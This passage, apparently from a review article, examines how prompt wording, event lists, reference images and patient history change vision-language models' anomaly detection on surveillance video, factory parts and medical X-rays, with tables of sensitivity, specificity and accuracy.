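The largest gain came with one of the medium prompts, which defined an anomaly as behaviour that is "out of the ordinary, unexpected, unsafe" or inconsistent with normal activity, and instructed the model to treat routine actions as normal. On three-second ShanghaiTech clips, this prompt had a recall of 4.5%, a precision of 100% and an F1 score of 0.09. Adding the list raised recall to 53.3% and F1 to 0.64 but lowered precision to 81%. These percentages fit a test set with about 315 anomalous clips. On such a set, the list would have raised correct flags from 14 to 168 and false flags from 0 to 39.

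The table averages recall on three-second clips over the four prompts of each length.

| Prompts | ShanghaiTech, no list | ShanghaiTech, with list | CHAD, no list | CHAD, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9.8% | 40.0% | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 3.1% | 41.7% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Long | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.9% | 16.7% |
| Written by the researchers | 5.1% | 35.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Without the list, lengthening the prompts with more general description of the task did not help. The short prompts had the highest recall on both datasets, perhaps because the longer ones included descriptions of what to regard as normal. Adding the list helped at every length. On two-second CHAD clips, it raised the F1 of the 120-word prompt from 0.04, among the lowest in the study, to 0.48, the highest on that dataset.

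But the list was not always enough. With one long prompt, it raised recall on three-second ShanghaiTech clips only from 3% to 9%. The reason is unclear because the paper prints five of its thirteen prompts, and this is not one of them. Although CHAD's video is sharper, the list raised F1 there by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.34 on ShanghaiTech. Adding the list to the researchers' own prompt slightly lowered recall on three-second CHAD clips.

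Even the best F1 score is modest. If half the clips were anomalous, a model that labeled every clip anomalous would have an F1 of 0.67. Yao and colleagues do not report how many clips were normal, so their results give sensitivity but not specificity.

### What the list changes

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacks "intent", not "sight". They think it falls back on "normal" when it has no specific events to watch for, and that a list of events gives it the confidence to flag them. They also write that the models show high confidence, but the study did not measure this. The researchers kept only the 1 or 0, not the probability behind it.

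The list could have lowered the threshold by suggesting that fights and thefts were likely in these videos, or it could have clarified what the researchers meant by "anomaly". Yao and colleagues point out that a person running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. If a dataset labels running as an anomaly but the prompt describes everyday actions as normal, 0 is a reasonable answer, although it counts as a miss.

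People who build surveillance systems try to reduce this ambiguity in their prompts. *QVAD* (2026) describes a system that needs a rewritten scoring prompt for each benchmark because each defines an anomaly differently. Its prompt for one dataset lists eleven kinds of event and includes an instruction to be conservative because normal activity is far more common, which puts a base rate into the request. The prompt in *MoG-VLM* (2026) lists both normal and anomalous behaviour so that the system does not depend on the model's own definition of an anomaly.

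Some of Yao and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the threshold explanation. One of their short prompts produced a few false alarms even without the list, with about 56 correct flags and 12 false ones on three-second ShanghaiTech clips. With the list, it produced about 151 and 36. Roughly 80% of the additional flags were correct, about the same share as before. If the set had equal numbers of normal and anomalous clips, the criterion would have fallen from 1.35 to 0.63, a large shift towards answering "anomalous", and d′ would have risen from 0.85 to 1.15. The rise in d′ is small enough to be due to chance. With this prompt, the list clearly made the model more likely to flag both kinds of clip, and may also have helped it distinguish them.

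In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that a list can improve discrimination, because they report false alarms. They tested four small open models on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crime, accident and similar events. The unguided prompt asked only for a short description of the main actions. The guided prompt listed all 13 kinds and "Normal", each with a brief definition. In both cases, a separate language model read the VLM's text and chose the best-fitting label. A third version added four example images, each showing a crime or an accident.

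| Model | AUC: unguided | AUC: guided | AUC: with examples | False alarms: unguided | False alarms: guided | False alarms: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 11% | 22% | 69% |
| NVILA-8B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 81% | 20% | 5% |

The guided prompt raised the AUC of all four models, and only Gemma 3 produced noticeably more false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would have left AUC unchanged and added false alarms. The examples were less reliable. They reduced VideoLLaMA3's false alarms but more than tripled those of Gemma 3 and NVILA.

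Part of the gain may have come from the second step, though. Guided answers had to begin with one of the listed labels, which makes them easier for a text classifier to sort than free descriptions. Turning a video into text also loses information. In *Probe-VAD* (2026), scoring UCF-Crime from the video itself gave an AUC 5.6 points higher than scoring it from captions, but the difference on another dataset was only 0.4 points. Benschop and colleagues ran each test once.

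Poor visual recognition is harder to dismiss as a cause than Yao and colleagues suggest, but its extent seems to depend on the event. Benschop and colleagues ran a simpler test in which four models could answer only "Fighting" or "Normal". Specificity ranged from 76% to 92%, which together with the models' accuracy implies a sensitivity of roughly 75% to 93%. Small models can therefore recognise most fights in short clips when the prompt names fighting. *FineVAU* (2026), which scores descriptions of whole surveillance videos, reports much worse results. The models it tested identified events with a mean accuracy of only 12.2%, and they often described abnormal events as normal, such as calling a fight a conversation. The paper attributes this partly to a bias towards normality and partly to training on videos that are sharper and less cluttered than surveillance footage.

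A model can also extract evidence of an anomaly without reporting it. Song and Lee looked only at images and video segments for which four open VLMs had answered "No". The probability of "Yes" still tended to be higher for the anomalies on all four benchmarks, two of video and two of factory parts, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.89. Using the test labels to pick the best possible threshold improved the yes-or-no results by 1 to 28 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Song and Lee did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but if it behaves similarly, some of the anomalies it missed were probably close to its threshold, and a list could have been enough to raise them above it.

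### Building suspicion into the reasoning

In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) argue that VLMs have a "normality bias" because their training data contains far more ordinary scenes than crimes, and that asking a model to reason step by step makes the bias worse. Their remedy, Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts (CoAT), is a more forceful change to the prompt that ends the reasoning with a set of questions about crime.

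CoAT divides the work among three roles. The Witness, a VLM (here Qwen2.5-VL-7B), answers questions about the video. The Detective, a language model, writes the questions, and the Supervisor, another language model, decides what to explore next. They first examine the setting, the people, their social relations or the events without looking for a crime. The Witness then answers a fixed set of crime-related questions, and the Supervisor uses all the answers to classify the video.

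On UCF-Crime, the F1 score for telling normal from abnormal videos rose from 40.3% with a direct prompt to 52.1% with the best version of CoAT, whose first stage covered events. On BetterUCF, a set of clearer videos the researchers assembled, the score rose from 78.9% to between 86.3% and 88.8%, depending on the CoAT version.

The crime questions may account for little of the gain on UCF-Crime. Domingos and colleagues also tested four standard reasoning methods without such questions. The best of them, which splits the reasoning into independent layers, reached 51.7%, almost the same as CoAT. All four did better than the direct prompt, so the detection results do not support the claim that ordinary reasoning strengthens a bias towards normal. The results for naming the type of event fit the claim somewhat better. On UCF-Crime, the direct prompt scored 48.3% at this task, the standard reasoning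 methods between 27% and 36%, and the best version of CoAT 42.7%.

The paper reports only F1 scores, so CoAT's false-alarm rate is unknown. This is a serious gap for a method designed to make a model more likely to flag anomalies. Calling every video abnormal would give an F1 of 67% on an evenly split set, higher than any detection score in the paper's UCF-Crime results. A gain of 12 points could therefore come entirely from a lower threshold for calling a video abnormal.

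Video quality seems to have mattered more than the reasoning method. With the same direct prompt, the F1 score was almost 39 points higher on BetterUCF than on UCF-Crime. Resolution may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different videos and perhaps different shares of abnormal ones, which also affects F1. But the gap is large enough to make it unlikely that the model could already detect the crimes and needed only a more suspiciously worded prompt.

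### MMAD and the state of factory inspection

What counts as an anomaly is usually clearer in a factory, because a photograph of a good part shows what the product should look like. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of VLMs on factory inspection. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images, taken from four public collections that cover 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. GPT-4V wrote the questions with the defects marked in red, and 26 people then spent over 200 hours removing faulty questions.

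The questions cover seven tasks. One is to decide whether the part has a defect, four concern the defect's type, location, appearance and likely effect, and two concern the product itself. By default, the model also receives a photograph of a normal example of the same product. The score for detecting defects is balanced accuracy.

The best average in 2024 was GPT-4o's 74.9%. Later models have higher averages, but some of them are no better at detecting defects.

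| Tested | Average over seven tasks | Detecting a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2% | 83.1% |

The figures for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B come from *ADClaw* (November 2026), and those for the two Gemini models from *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026). In *AnomalyClaw* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 76.2%, and 79.2% as part of an agent that uses tools to check its initial answer. Models do well on average partly because they are good at recognising products. GPT-5-mini named the product correctly 94% of the time, but its defect detection was only 14 points better than chance.

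Training on factory images can improve detection. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) reports that a tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 82.2% balanced accuracy on six other factory datasets, compared with 60.8% for the original model and 65.3% for GPT-4o.

### Which way the factory errors go

Jiang and colleagues also list each model's sensitivity, which can be combined with its balanced accuracy to calculate specificity. For newer models, the best source is *MMR-AD* (2026), by Yao, Qian and colleagues, who are a different team from the one that ran the surveillance study. They assembled 127,137 images of 188 kinds of product and tested general-purpose VLMs on four parts of the collection. Each model received a normal reference image, the image to inspect, and an instruction to look carefully for defects and give the coordinates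 of any it found. *MMR-AD* reports accuracy, sensitivity and precision as averages over product types, so the specificities below are estimates. The rows labelled VisA use one of the four parts, which contains circuit boards, candles and other products.

| Test | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD, 2024 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5% | 99% |
| MMAD, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 89% |
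| MMAD, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 92% |
| MMAD, 2024 | GPT-4o | 67% | 70% |
| MMAD, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | 39% |
| MMAD, 2024 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| MMR-AD, VisA, 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | About 85% |
| MMR-AD, VisA, 2026 | GPT-5 | 95% | About 30% |
| MMR-AD, VisA, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | About 25% |
| MMR-AD, VisA, 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 99% | Under 10% |

The factory data do not show a general default to "normal". In 2024 some models leaned towards "normal" and others towards "abnormal", and Google's two Gemini 1.5 models erred in opposite directions on the same questions. In MMR-AD most general-purpose models leaned towards "abnormal", as Yao, Qian and colleagues note, and a few called almost every part defective.

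The wording may have contributed to this, because a prompt that tells a model to inspect carefully and asks for coordinates resembles the lesion questionnaires that were associated with false alarms in medical images. A reference photograph may also contribute, because two good parts are never quite identical and a model may report a harmless difference as a defect. Neither explains why Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given the same prompt and images, still missed half the defects.

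The models gave many correct "abnormal" answers without locating the defect. GPT-5 flagged 95% of the defective VisA parts, but its boxes matched only 31% of the marked defects, even though Yao, Qian and colleagues counted an overlap of just 0.1 as a match. Gemma 3 27B flagged 99% of the parts and located 1.4% of the defects.

### Reference images and lists of defects

A request to find a defect is sparse if it includes neither a picture of a good item nor a description of what can go wrong. Yao, Qian and colleagues tested both additions on four parts of their collection, including MVTec AD. They used Anomaly-R1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained on other parts of the collection. For the description, they listed defects specific to each product, such as "broken" or "missing component", and told the model to disregard other minor differences.

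| Given to the model | MVTec AD: accuracy | MVTec AD: sensitivity | MVTec AD: precision | VisA: accuracy | VisA: sensitivity | VisA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 81.7% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 62.5% | 52.2% | 80.8% |
| Image and normal reference | 88.8% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 74.9% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Image, reference and list of defects | 91.0% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 83.7% |

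On VisA, the reference image raised sensitivity by 20 points and precision slightly. Specificity stayed at roughly 80%, so the model was better at telling good parts from bad ones and was not simply flagging more parts. The list added another five points of sensitivity with no loss of precision.

The same kind of list had a different effect on the other two datasets. On the metal parts in MPDD, it raised sensitivity from 74% to 93% but lowered precision from 78% to 71%. These figures imply that specificity fell from about 65% to about 45%, which roughly cancelled the gain in sensitivity. On MVTec 3D, sensitivity rose by 14 points and precision fell by 4.5. Naming the possible defects therefore improved discrimination on two datasets and mainly lowered the threshold for reporting a defect on the other two, which suggests that the surveillance lists could have had either effect.

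Anomaly-R1 was trained on pairs of images, so an ordinary VLM may depend less on a reference. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection* gives results for untuned models on MMAD's detection task. Adding a normal reference raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 60.4% to 71.8% and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 67.1% to 73.1%, but it lowered the balanced accuracy of the Qwen3-VL-8B version that writes out its reasoning from 63.1% to 52.3%. When Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024, most of the open models gained nothing or got worse, so the ability to use a reference seems fairly recent and still uneven.

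Here too, the relevance of the example images mattered more than their number. In the 2024 tests, InternVL2-40B had a balanced accuracy of 63.8% with one randomly chosen normal image, 63.7% with two, and 67.8% with one chosen for its similarity to the part being inspected.

*Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* reports the same pattern with text. It describes a system that looks up written notes on a product's normal appearance and typical defects. With no notes, accuracy averaged 82.0% on MVTec AD and VisA. Adding notes on the two product types that best matched the image raised it to 84.9%. Adding notes on two random product types, which made the prompt longer but gave the model no useful information about the part, lowered it to 81.1%.

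### When the question assumes there is no defect

In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested mainly small models that a factory could run on its own equipment. They wrote 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open-ended questions about 410 images from MVTec AD and VisA. Some questions came with a single image, and others also included a defect-free reference image. Another group of questions had no valid answer, such as one about the voltage rating of a medicine capsule.

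With a reference, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was higher for Qwen3-VL-4B (84.9% against 76.6%) and GPT-5 Nano (79.6% against 74.2%). It was lower for InternVL2-4B (46.1% against 57.6%) and almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash (86.8% against 86.1%). The two sets contained different questions, so the reference may not explain all of each difference. The paper does not give sensitivity and specificity separately.

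Models also varied widely on the questions without a valid answer. In the multiple-choice format, Gemini 3 Flash handled 97% of them correctly and Qwen3-VL-4B 86%, but most of the small models scored below 65%. When models had to reply in their own words, even Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only about 3 out of 5 on these questions. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its judgements agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time.

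Arunan and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-4B an image of a cut cable, asked whether it had any defects, and told the model to describe and locate any it found. The model reported exposed, frayed copper wires at the centre right. When given the same image with the request "Confirm that there are no major defects in the object shown," it replied that there were none and described the insulation as intact. Poor vision cannot explain the wrong answer, since the model had described the damage when the question was neutral. The second request was also about half as long and left out the instruction to describe and locate defects, which may have contributed to the change. Arunan and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the problem, and they do not report how often a request for confirmation changes the answer.

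## Prompt experiments on medical images

When researchers keep a medical image fixed and change only the text, the results are harder to interpret because the text often hints at the diagnosis. If a model identifies pneumonia on an X-ray only when the prompt mentions a fever and a cough, the text may have helped it interpret the image, or the model may be inferring pneumonia from the symptoms. The text may also have lowered the model's threshold for reporting disease.

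The content of the added text helps to separate these explanations. A new prompt style is the same for every patient, so it can't reveal who is ill and can only change the threshold or how the model uses the image. A patient's history can reveal the diagnosis, so a study that adds one needs another check, such as showing the model a normal image with the same history.

### Three prompt styles

Yang and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B on the private X-rays, where it found so little, as part of a larger stress test. They also tested MedGemma-4B and CheXagent, and added 50 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, again half normal and half abnormal. They used three prompts. The detailed prompt required findings in the lungs, the heart and the spaces around the lungs, followed by a diagnosis from a list. The short prompt required definite findings and a diagnosis from the list, and the labels-only prompt required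 only one line of labels. The researchers ran each prompt both directly and through a four-stage workflow.

Each cell below gives the number of normal cases that the model called normal, then the number of abnormal cases in which it named at least one correct finding. Both are out of 25.

| Model and X-rays | Workflow | Detailed | Short | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, MIMIC-CXR | Direct | 25 / 5 | 25 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
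| MedGemma-27B, MIMIC-CXR | Four stages | 23 / 14 | 20 / 11 | 24 / 10 |
| MedGemma-27B, private | Direct | 25 / 2 | 25 / 1 | 25 / 2 |
| MedGemma-27B, private | Four stages | 22 / 9 | 16 / 16 | 25 / 5 |
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | Direct | 24 / 10 | 25 / 13 | 24 / 11 |
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | Four stages | 24 / 8 | 22 / 11 | 23 / 10 |
| MedGemma-4B, private | Direct | 22 / 6 | 21 / 7 | 24 / 2 |
| MedGemma-4B, private | Four stages | 23 / 7 | 20 / 7 | 23 / 5 |
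| CheXagent, MIMIC-CXR | Direct | 3 / 12 | 3 / 11 | 3 / 11 |
| CheXagent, MIMIC-CXR | Four stages | 10 / 6 | 18 / 3 | 16 / 7 |
| CheXagent, private | Direct | 16 / 23 | 14 / 23 | 21 / 20 |
| CheXagent, private | Four stages | 24 / 7 | 25 / 6 | 25 / 3 |

When used directly, MedGemma-27B called every normal X-ray normal with all three prompts, but it named a correct finding in only 4% to 32% of the abnormal ones. The short prompt was not consistently worse than the others: it produced the most correct findings for MedGemma-4B on both sets and for MedGemma-27B on MIMIC-CXR, but the fewest for MedGemma-27B on the private set. For the two MedGemma models, changing the prompt changed the number of abnormal cases with a correct finding by at most five. The model and the images mattered more. With the same detailed prompt, CheXagent recognised 16 of the 25 normal private X-rays but only 3 of the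 25 from MIMIC-CXR.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the "normal" answers. In the detailed prompt, the researchers told the models not to report a finding "unless there is clear evidence for it", and in the short one they asked for "only definite findings". A model that calls a doubtful case normal under these prompts is following instructions. But the researchers' example of the labels-only prompt contains no such warning, and MedGemma-27B did no better with it. All three prompts also listed the possible diagnoses. This kind of addition had sharply raised recall in surveillance video, but MedGemma-27B still defaulted to "normal".

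Restrepo and colleagues compared four prompts that contained the same information in different forms: a plain question, step-by-step instructions, a formal consultation request and a checklist. Eight VLMs were tested on whether they could identify a chest X-ray as abnormal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between a model's answers to the four versions was 0.75 for GPT-5, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.39 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. The newer and larger models were fairly stable, but every prompt also included text from the patient's record, so a model could give consistent answers by relying on that text even if it did not interpret the X-ray consistently.

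### A workflow with opposite effects

Yang and colleagues call their four-stage workflow multi-agent, but the same model performs every stage, without further training. The model first lists everything it can see without giving a diagnosis. It then turns the list into candidate diagnoses, as a radiologist would. Next, it reviews the candidates as an internal medicine doctor would and removes implausible ones. Finally, it reconciles the two opinions.

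MedGemma-27B benefited most from the workflow. With the detailed prompt on MIMIC-CXR, it named a correct finding in 14 abnormal cases instead of 5, and misjudged only two normal cases that it had previously got right. One patient had an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The model answered "Normal" when asked directly, but with the workflow it identified the enlarged heart and the fluid in the lungs. With the short prompt on the private set, it named a correct finding in 16 abnormal cases instead of 1, but misjudged nine normal X-rays that it had previously got right. Much of that gain probably comes from a lower threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal.

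The workflow made CheXagent answer "normal" more often. On the private set, CheXagent named a correct finding in 20 of the 25 abnormal cases with the labels-only prompt, but in only 3 with the workflow. In one case, the workflow changed its answer from a correct report of an enlarged heart to "Normal".

Yang and colleagues also report how often each model answered "Normal" for an abnormal X-ray. Their figure of 30% for MedGemma-27B with the detailed prompt on MIMIC-CXR makes sense only as a share of all 50 X-rays, since 30% of the 25 abnormal ones would be 7.5. On that reading, the model called 15 of the 25 abnormal X-rays normal when used directly and 5 with the workflow. For CheXagent with the labels-only prompt on the private set, the number rose from 5 to 22 with the workflow. CheXagent gave a correct finding in 20 cases when used directly and 3 with the workflow, so the counts add up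 to 25 both times, which supports this reading.

The researchers attribute the opposite effects to how much each model writes. MedGemma-27B writes long answers, so it can record findings in the listing stage before choosing between normal and abnormal. CheXagent writes little, so its listing stage passes on little evidence. Later stages then discount weakly stated findings, and when the stages disagree, the last one tends to default to "Normal". With the labels-only prompt on the private set, CheXagent averaged 22 tokens for the workflow and MedGemma-27B averaged 67. The explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it by removing stages one at a time. MedGemma-4B's results changed by no more than three cases in any comparison.

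They suggest running the workflow only on X-rays that need it. Their most successful simple rule ran it when the direct answer shared no label with the correct one. A hospital could not apply this rule because it would already need to know the diagnosis. Another rule would have run the workflow when the direct answer was "Normal" and the case was rated as complex, but no case met both conditions.

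### Wording that suggests disease

A prompt can move the model's threshold a long way without improving how well it reads the image. In *Prompt-Induced Bias in Vision Language Models*, Li and Chong tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on 200 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, half of whom had pneumonia. The four prompts ranged from a neutral question to one that suggested the answer. Sensitivity rose from 18% with the neutral prompt to 99% with the leading one, but the AUC stayed between 0.35 and 0.53, so the model never separated sick children from healthy ones noticeably better than chance. If Li and Chong calculated the AUC from the model's binary answers, it equals balanced accuracy, and the leading prompt's specificity was at most 7%.

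However, telling a model to lean towards "abnormal" does not always work. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested three models in March 2026 on 4,813 chest X-rays, nearly all showing a tube or catheter. The models had to identify each device and say whether its position was normal or abnormal. Only the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a rule to choose "abnormal" when uncertain. Claude still flagged none of the 10 misplaced breathing tubes, none of the 38 misplaced stomach tubes and about 7 of the 347 misplaced central venous catheters.

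Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did not receive that rule, made the opposite error on breathing tubes. It flagged 6 of the 10 misplaced ones, but its specificity was only 22%. Two radiologists who read 377 of the same image files outperformed all three models in every comparison, so the images contained usable evidence about position.

Güzel and colleagues also tried three prompts on 103 of the X-rays. GPT-4o detected 32% of the breathing tubes with a one-paragraph prompt and 80% when told to reason about each device step by step. The short prompt worked better for Swan-Ganz catheters, which run through the heart into the pulmonary artery. It raised sensitivity from 40% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 70% for Gemini, though these round figures may come from as few as ten catheters. Some of the variation may also be chance, because GPT-4o often changed its answer when given the same X-ray and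 prompt again. The higher sensitivity may also reflect a lower threshold for reporting a device.

### Adding the patient's history

Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024), in *Revolution or risk?*, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, between October 2023 and January 2024. Its scores are now outdated, but the study's check for guessing from the text is still useful. They collected 206 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans and pictures of blood vessels, and asked "What is the most likely diagnosis?" With the image alone, GPT-4V was right in 8.3% of cases. When the request also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, its leading diagnosis was right in 29.1% of cases, and its suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 63.6%.

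In 47 cases, the history turned a wrong diagnosis into a correct one. Huppertz and colleagues paired each of these histories with a normal image of the same kind, and GPT-4V recognised only 4 of the 47 as normal. If it had based its correct diagnoses on the abnormal images, it should have answered "normal" far more often. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the history. The question may also have discouraged "normal" answers, since asking for the most likely diagnosis implies that there is one.

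Adding the history also turned five correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a man's dislocated shoulder from an X-ray alone. When the prompt also said that he was 58 and had shoulder pain, it diagnosed a pinched tendon instead. The model rated its confidence between 4 and 8 out of 10, and these ratings had no clear relation to whether it was right.

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the same hospital between December 2024 and March 2025, using seven newer systems and 180 images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, they report that adding the history raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. Gemini 2.0 went from 22% to 36%, GPT-4o from 13% to 33%, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model, from 2% to 19%. This time the researchers did not pair the histories with normal images. When they read the answers, they found that the models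 often gave symptoms or age as the reason for a diagnosis without mentioning anything in the image. They conclude that the gain in accuracy does not prove that the models understood the images better.

Without the history, the models mostly invented findings and rarely defaulted to normal. In 1,026 of 1,260 answers (81%), they described something that was not in the image or misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body. With the history, this share fell to 67%, but the drop does not show that the models examined the images more carefully. A model that guesses the right disease from the symptoms will describe the usual signs of that disease, and those signs will be in the image.

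The question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" implies that the patient has a disease, so it probably encouraged invented findings, as similar requests seem to have done in the accuracy studies. In the earlier study, GPT-4V received a normal CT scan with this question and described the scan as an X-ray of a foot with a bunion.

People seem to gain less from the history. *CheXthought*, a 2026 collection of human readings of chest X-rays, includes 25,666 images for which one annotator's reading referred to the clinical context and another's did not. The readings that referred to it were only 1.38 percentage points more accurate on average. The comparison is loose, because an annotator may have used the context without mentioning it. The benefit was largest for pneumothorax, enlarged heart and lung opacity. The stated reason for the X-ray often names or implies these findings, so human readers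 may also take part of the answer from the text.

### Teaching material before the X-ray

Cusick, Guy and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Structured Context on Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, gave ChatGPT extra information that was not about the patient. In a pilot study, they first gave it 50 chest X-rays from ten categories, apparently five from each, with the request "Diagnose this X-ray image." ChatGPT scored 28%. They then supplied a slide presentation with 100 labelled X-rays from the same categories, along with instructions for examining an image region by region. When they repeated the test, ChatGPT scored 62%.

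| Category | Request alone | With teaching material |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0% | 100% |
| Pneumothorax | 20% | 80% |
| Enlarged heart | 20% | 80% |
| Fluid around the lung | 40% | 80% |
| Foreign body | 40% | 100% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 60% | 100% |
| Feeding tube | 40% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 20% | 20% |
| Atelectasis | 40% | 20% |
| Rib fracture | 0% | 0% |

Compared with the GPT-4V result, this is better evidence that a model can use an image more effectively. The teaching material was the same for every patient, so it could not reveal which of the ten answers was right, and guessing at random among the ten categories would score about 10%. ChatGPT scored 62%, so it must have used the X-rays, unless something carried over from the first round, when it had seen the same images.

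However, the material also gave the model the ten possible answers. A patient's X-ray can show several things at once, and a model given the categories is more likely to name the one the researchers had in mind. Cusick and colleagues introduced the categories, example images and instructions together, so they cannot separate their effects. The score for rib fractures remained at zero even though the material named and illustrated them, which suggests that the model could not detect them. The test had no category for a normal X-ray, so the teaching material may also have increased false alarms. Each category had five images, so one image changes a category's score by 20 points, and the researchers sometimes gave partial credit.

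### Hip fractures found from the image alone

Newer models can detect some abnormalities without any patient history. In April 2026, Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 214 pelvic X-rays of patients with a hip fracture (*Between Accessibility and Reliability*). Each model read every X-ray six times, each time in a new session with different accompanying text. The table shows how often each model placed the fracture on the correct side.

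| Text about the fracture | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None: the model must decide whether there is one | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Correct side, but the model must decide whether there is one | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| A fracture is present | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| A fracture is present, correct side | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| A fracture is present, correct side, full history | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| A fracture is present, wrong side | 66.4% | 57.0% |

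In the first row, GPT-5.4 reported a fracture in 188 patients (87.9%) and Gemini in 202 (94.4%). Every patient had a fracture, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and detection alone proves little. Whether the model named the correct side is more informative. GPT-5.4 placed 19 of its fractures on the wrong side or gave no clear side. If these were guesses, about 19 of its correct sides were probably guesses too, which leaves roughly 150 patients (70%) in whom it located the fracture. The same reasoning gives about 66% for Gemini.

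This is strong evidence against the idea that VLMs default to "normal" whenever the text contains no hint. It does not cover every kind of sparse query, because the request asked specifically about a hip fracture and then about its type. The study included no normal X-rays, so it cannot show how many healthy hips the models would have called broken. Surgeons had operated on every fracture, so the set lacked those that only an MRI scan reveals.

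Including the correct side in the prompt improved the scores, as it would for any model that can copy a word. The full history also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at identifying whether the broken ends had moved apart, from 59% to 74% on 81 of the fractures, which is harder to explain by copying. Gemini's accuracy barely changed, from 42% to 41%. But the ends had moved apart in 70 of these patients, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 86%. GPT-5.4 may have just given that answer more often.

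The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors. When they classified the fracture as inside or outside the joint capsule, GPT-5.4's median confidence was 93 out of 100 for correct answers and 91 for wrong ones, and Gemini's was 95 for both. Gan-Or and colleagues also submitted 25 of the X-rays five times each with no text about the fracture. GPT-5.4 gave the same answers all five times for 21 of them, and Gemini for only 10, although Gemini's average stated confidence was higher (97 versus 90). The models' different sampling settings may explain some of this gap.

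### When the text is wrong or irrelevant

The last row of the table shows that a model's use of text can lower its accuracy. When the prompt named the wrong side instead of the correct one, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 24 points and Gemini's by 41. Naming the correct side had helped Gemini more than GPT-5.4, and naming the wrong side also hurt it more.

Gan-Or and colleagues point out that following the prompt may be reasonable, because it looks like a reliable source. If referral notes named the correct side 99 times in 100, a note would have a likelihood ratio of 99, and only strong evidence in the image could outweigh it. But a radiologist who saw a broken left hip and a note about the right one would ask which was correct. The models had no instruction to report such a conflict.

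Lee and colleagues, who found that misleading text overturned many correct answers, also measured the effect of truthful text. The table shows the share of 240 chest X-rays that a model labeled correctly when choosing from twelve labels.

| Model | Image only | True reason for the X-ray | False reason | True earlier report | False earlier report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 37.1% | 27.9% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
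| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 31.7% | 20.4% | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 21.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.7% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 8.3% | 22.9% | 5.4% | 28.3% | 4.6% |

With the image alone, Llama scored exactly what random guessing among twelve labels would give, so its improvement to 23% when given the true reason for the X-ray probably came from the text. GPT-5.5 improved less with the true reason, and MedGemma's score fell by two points.

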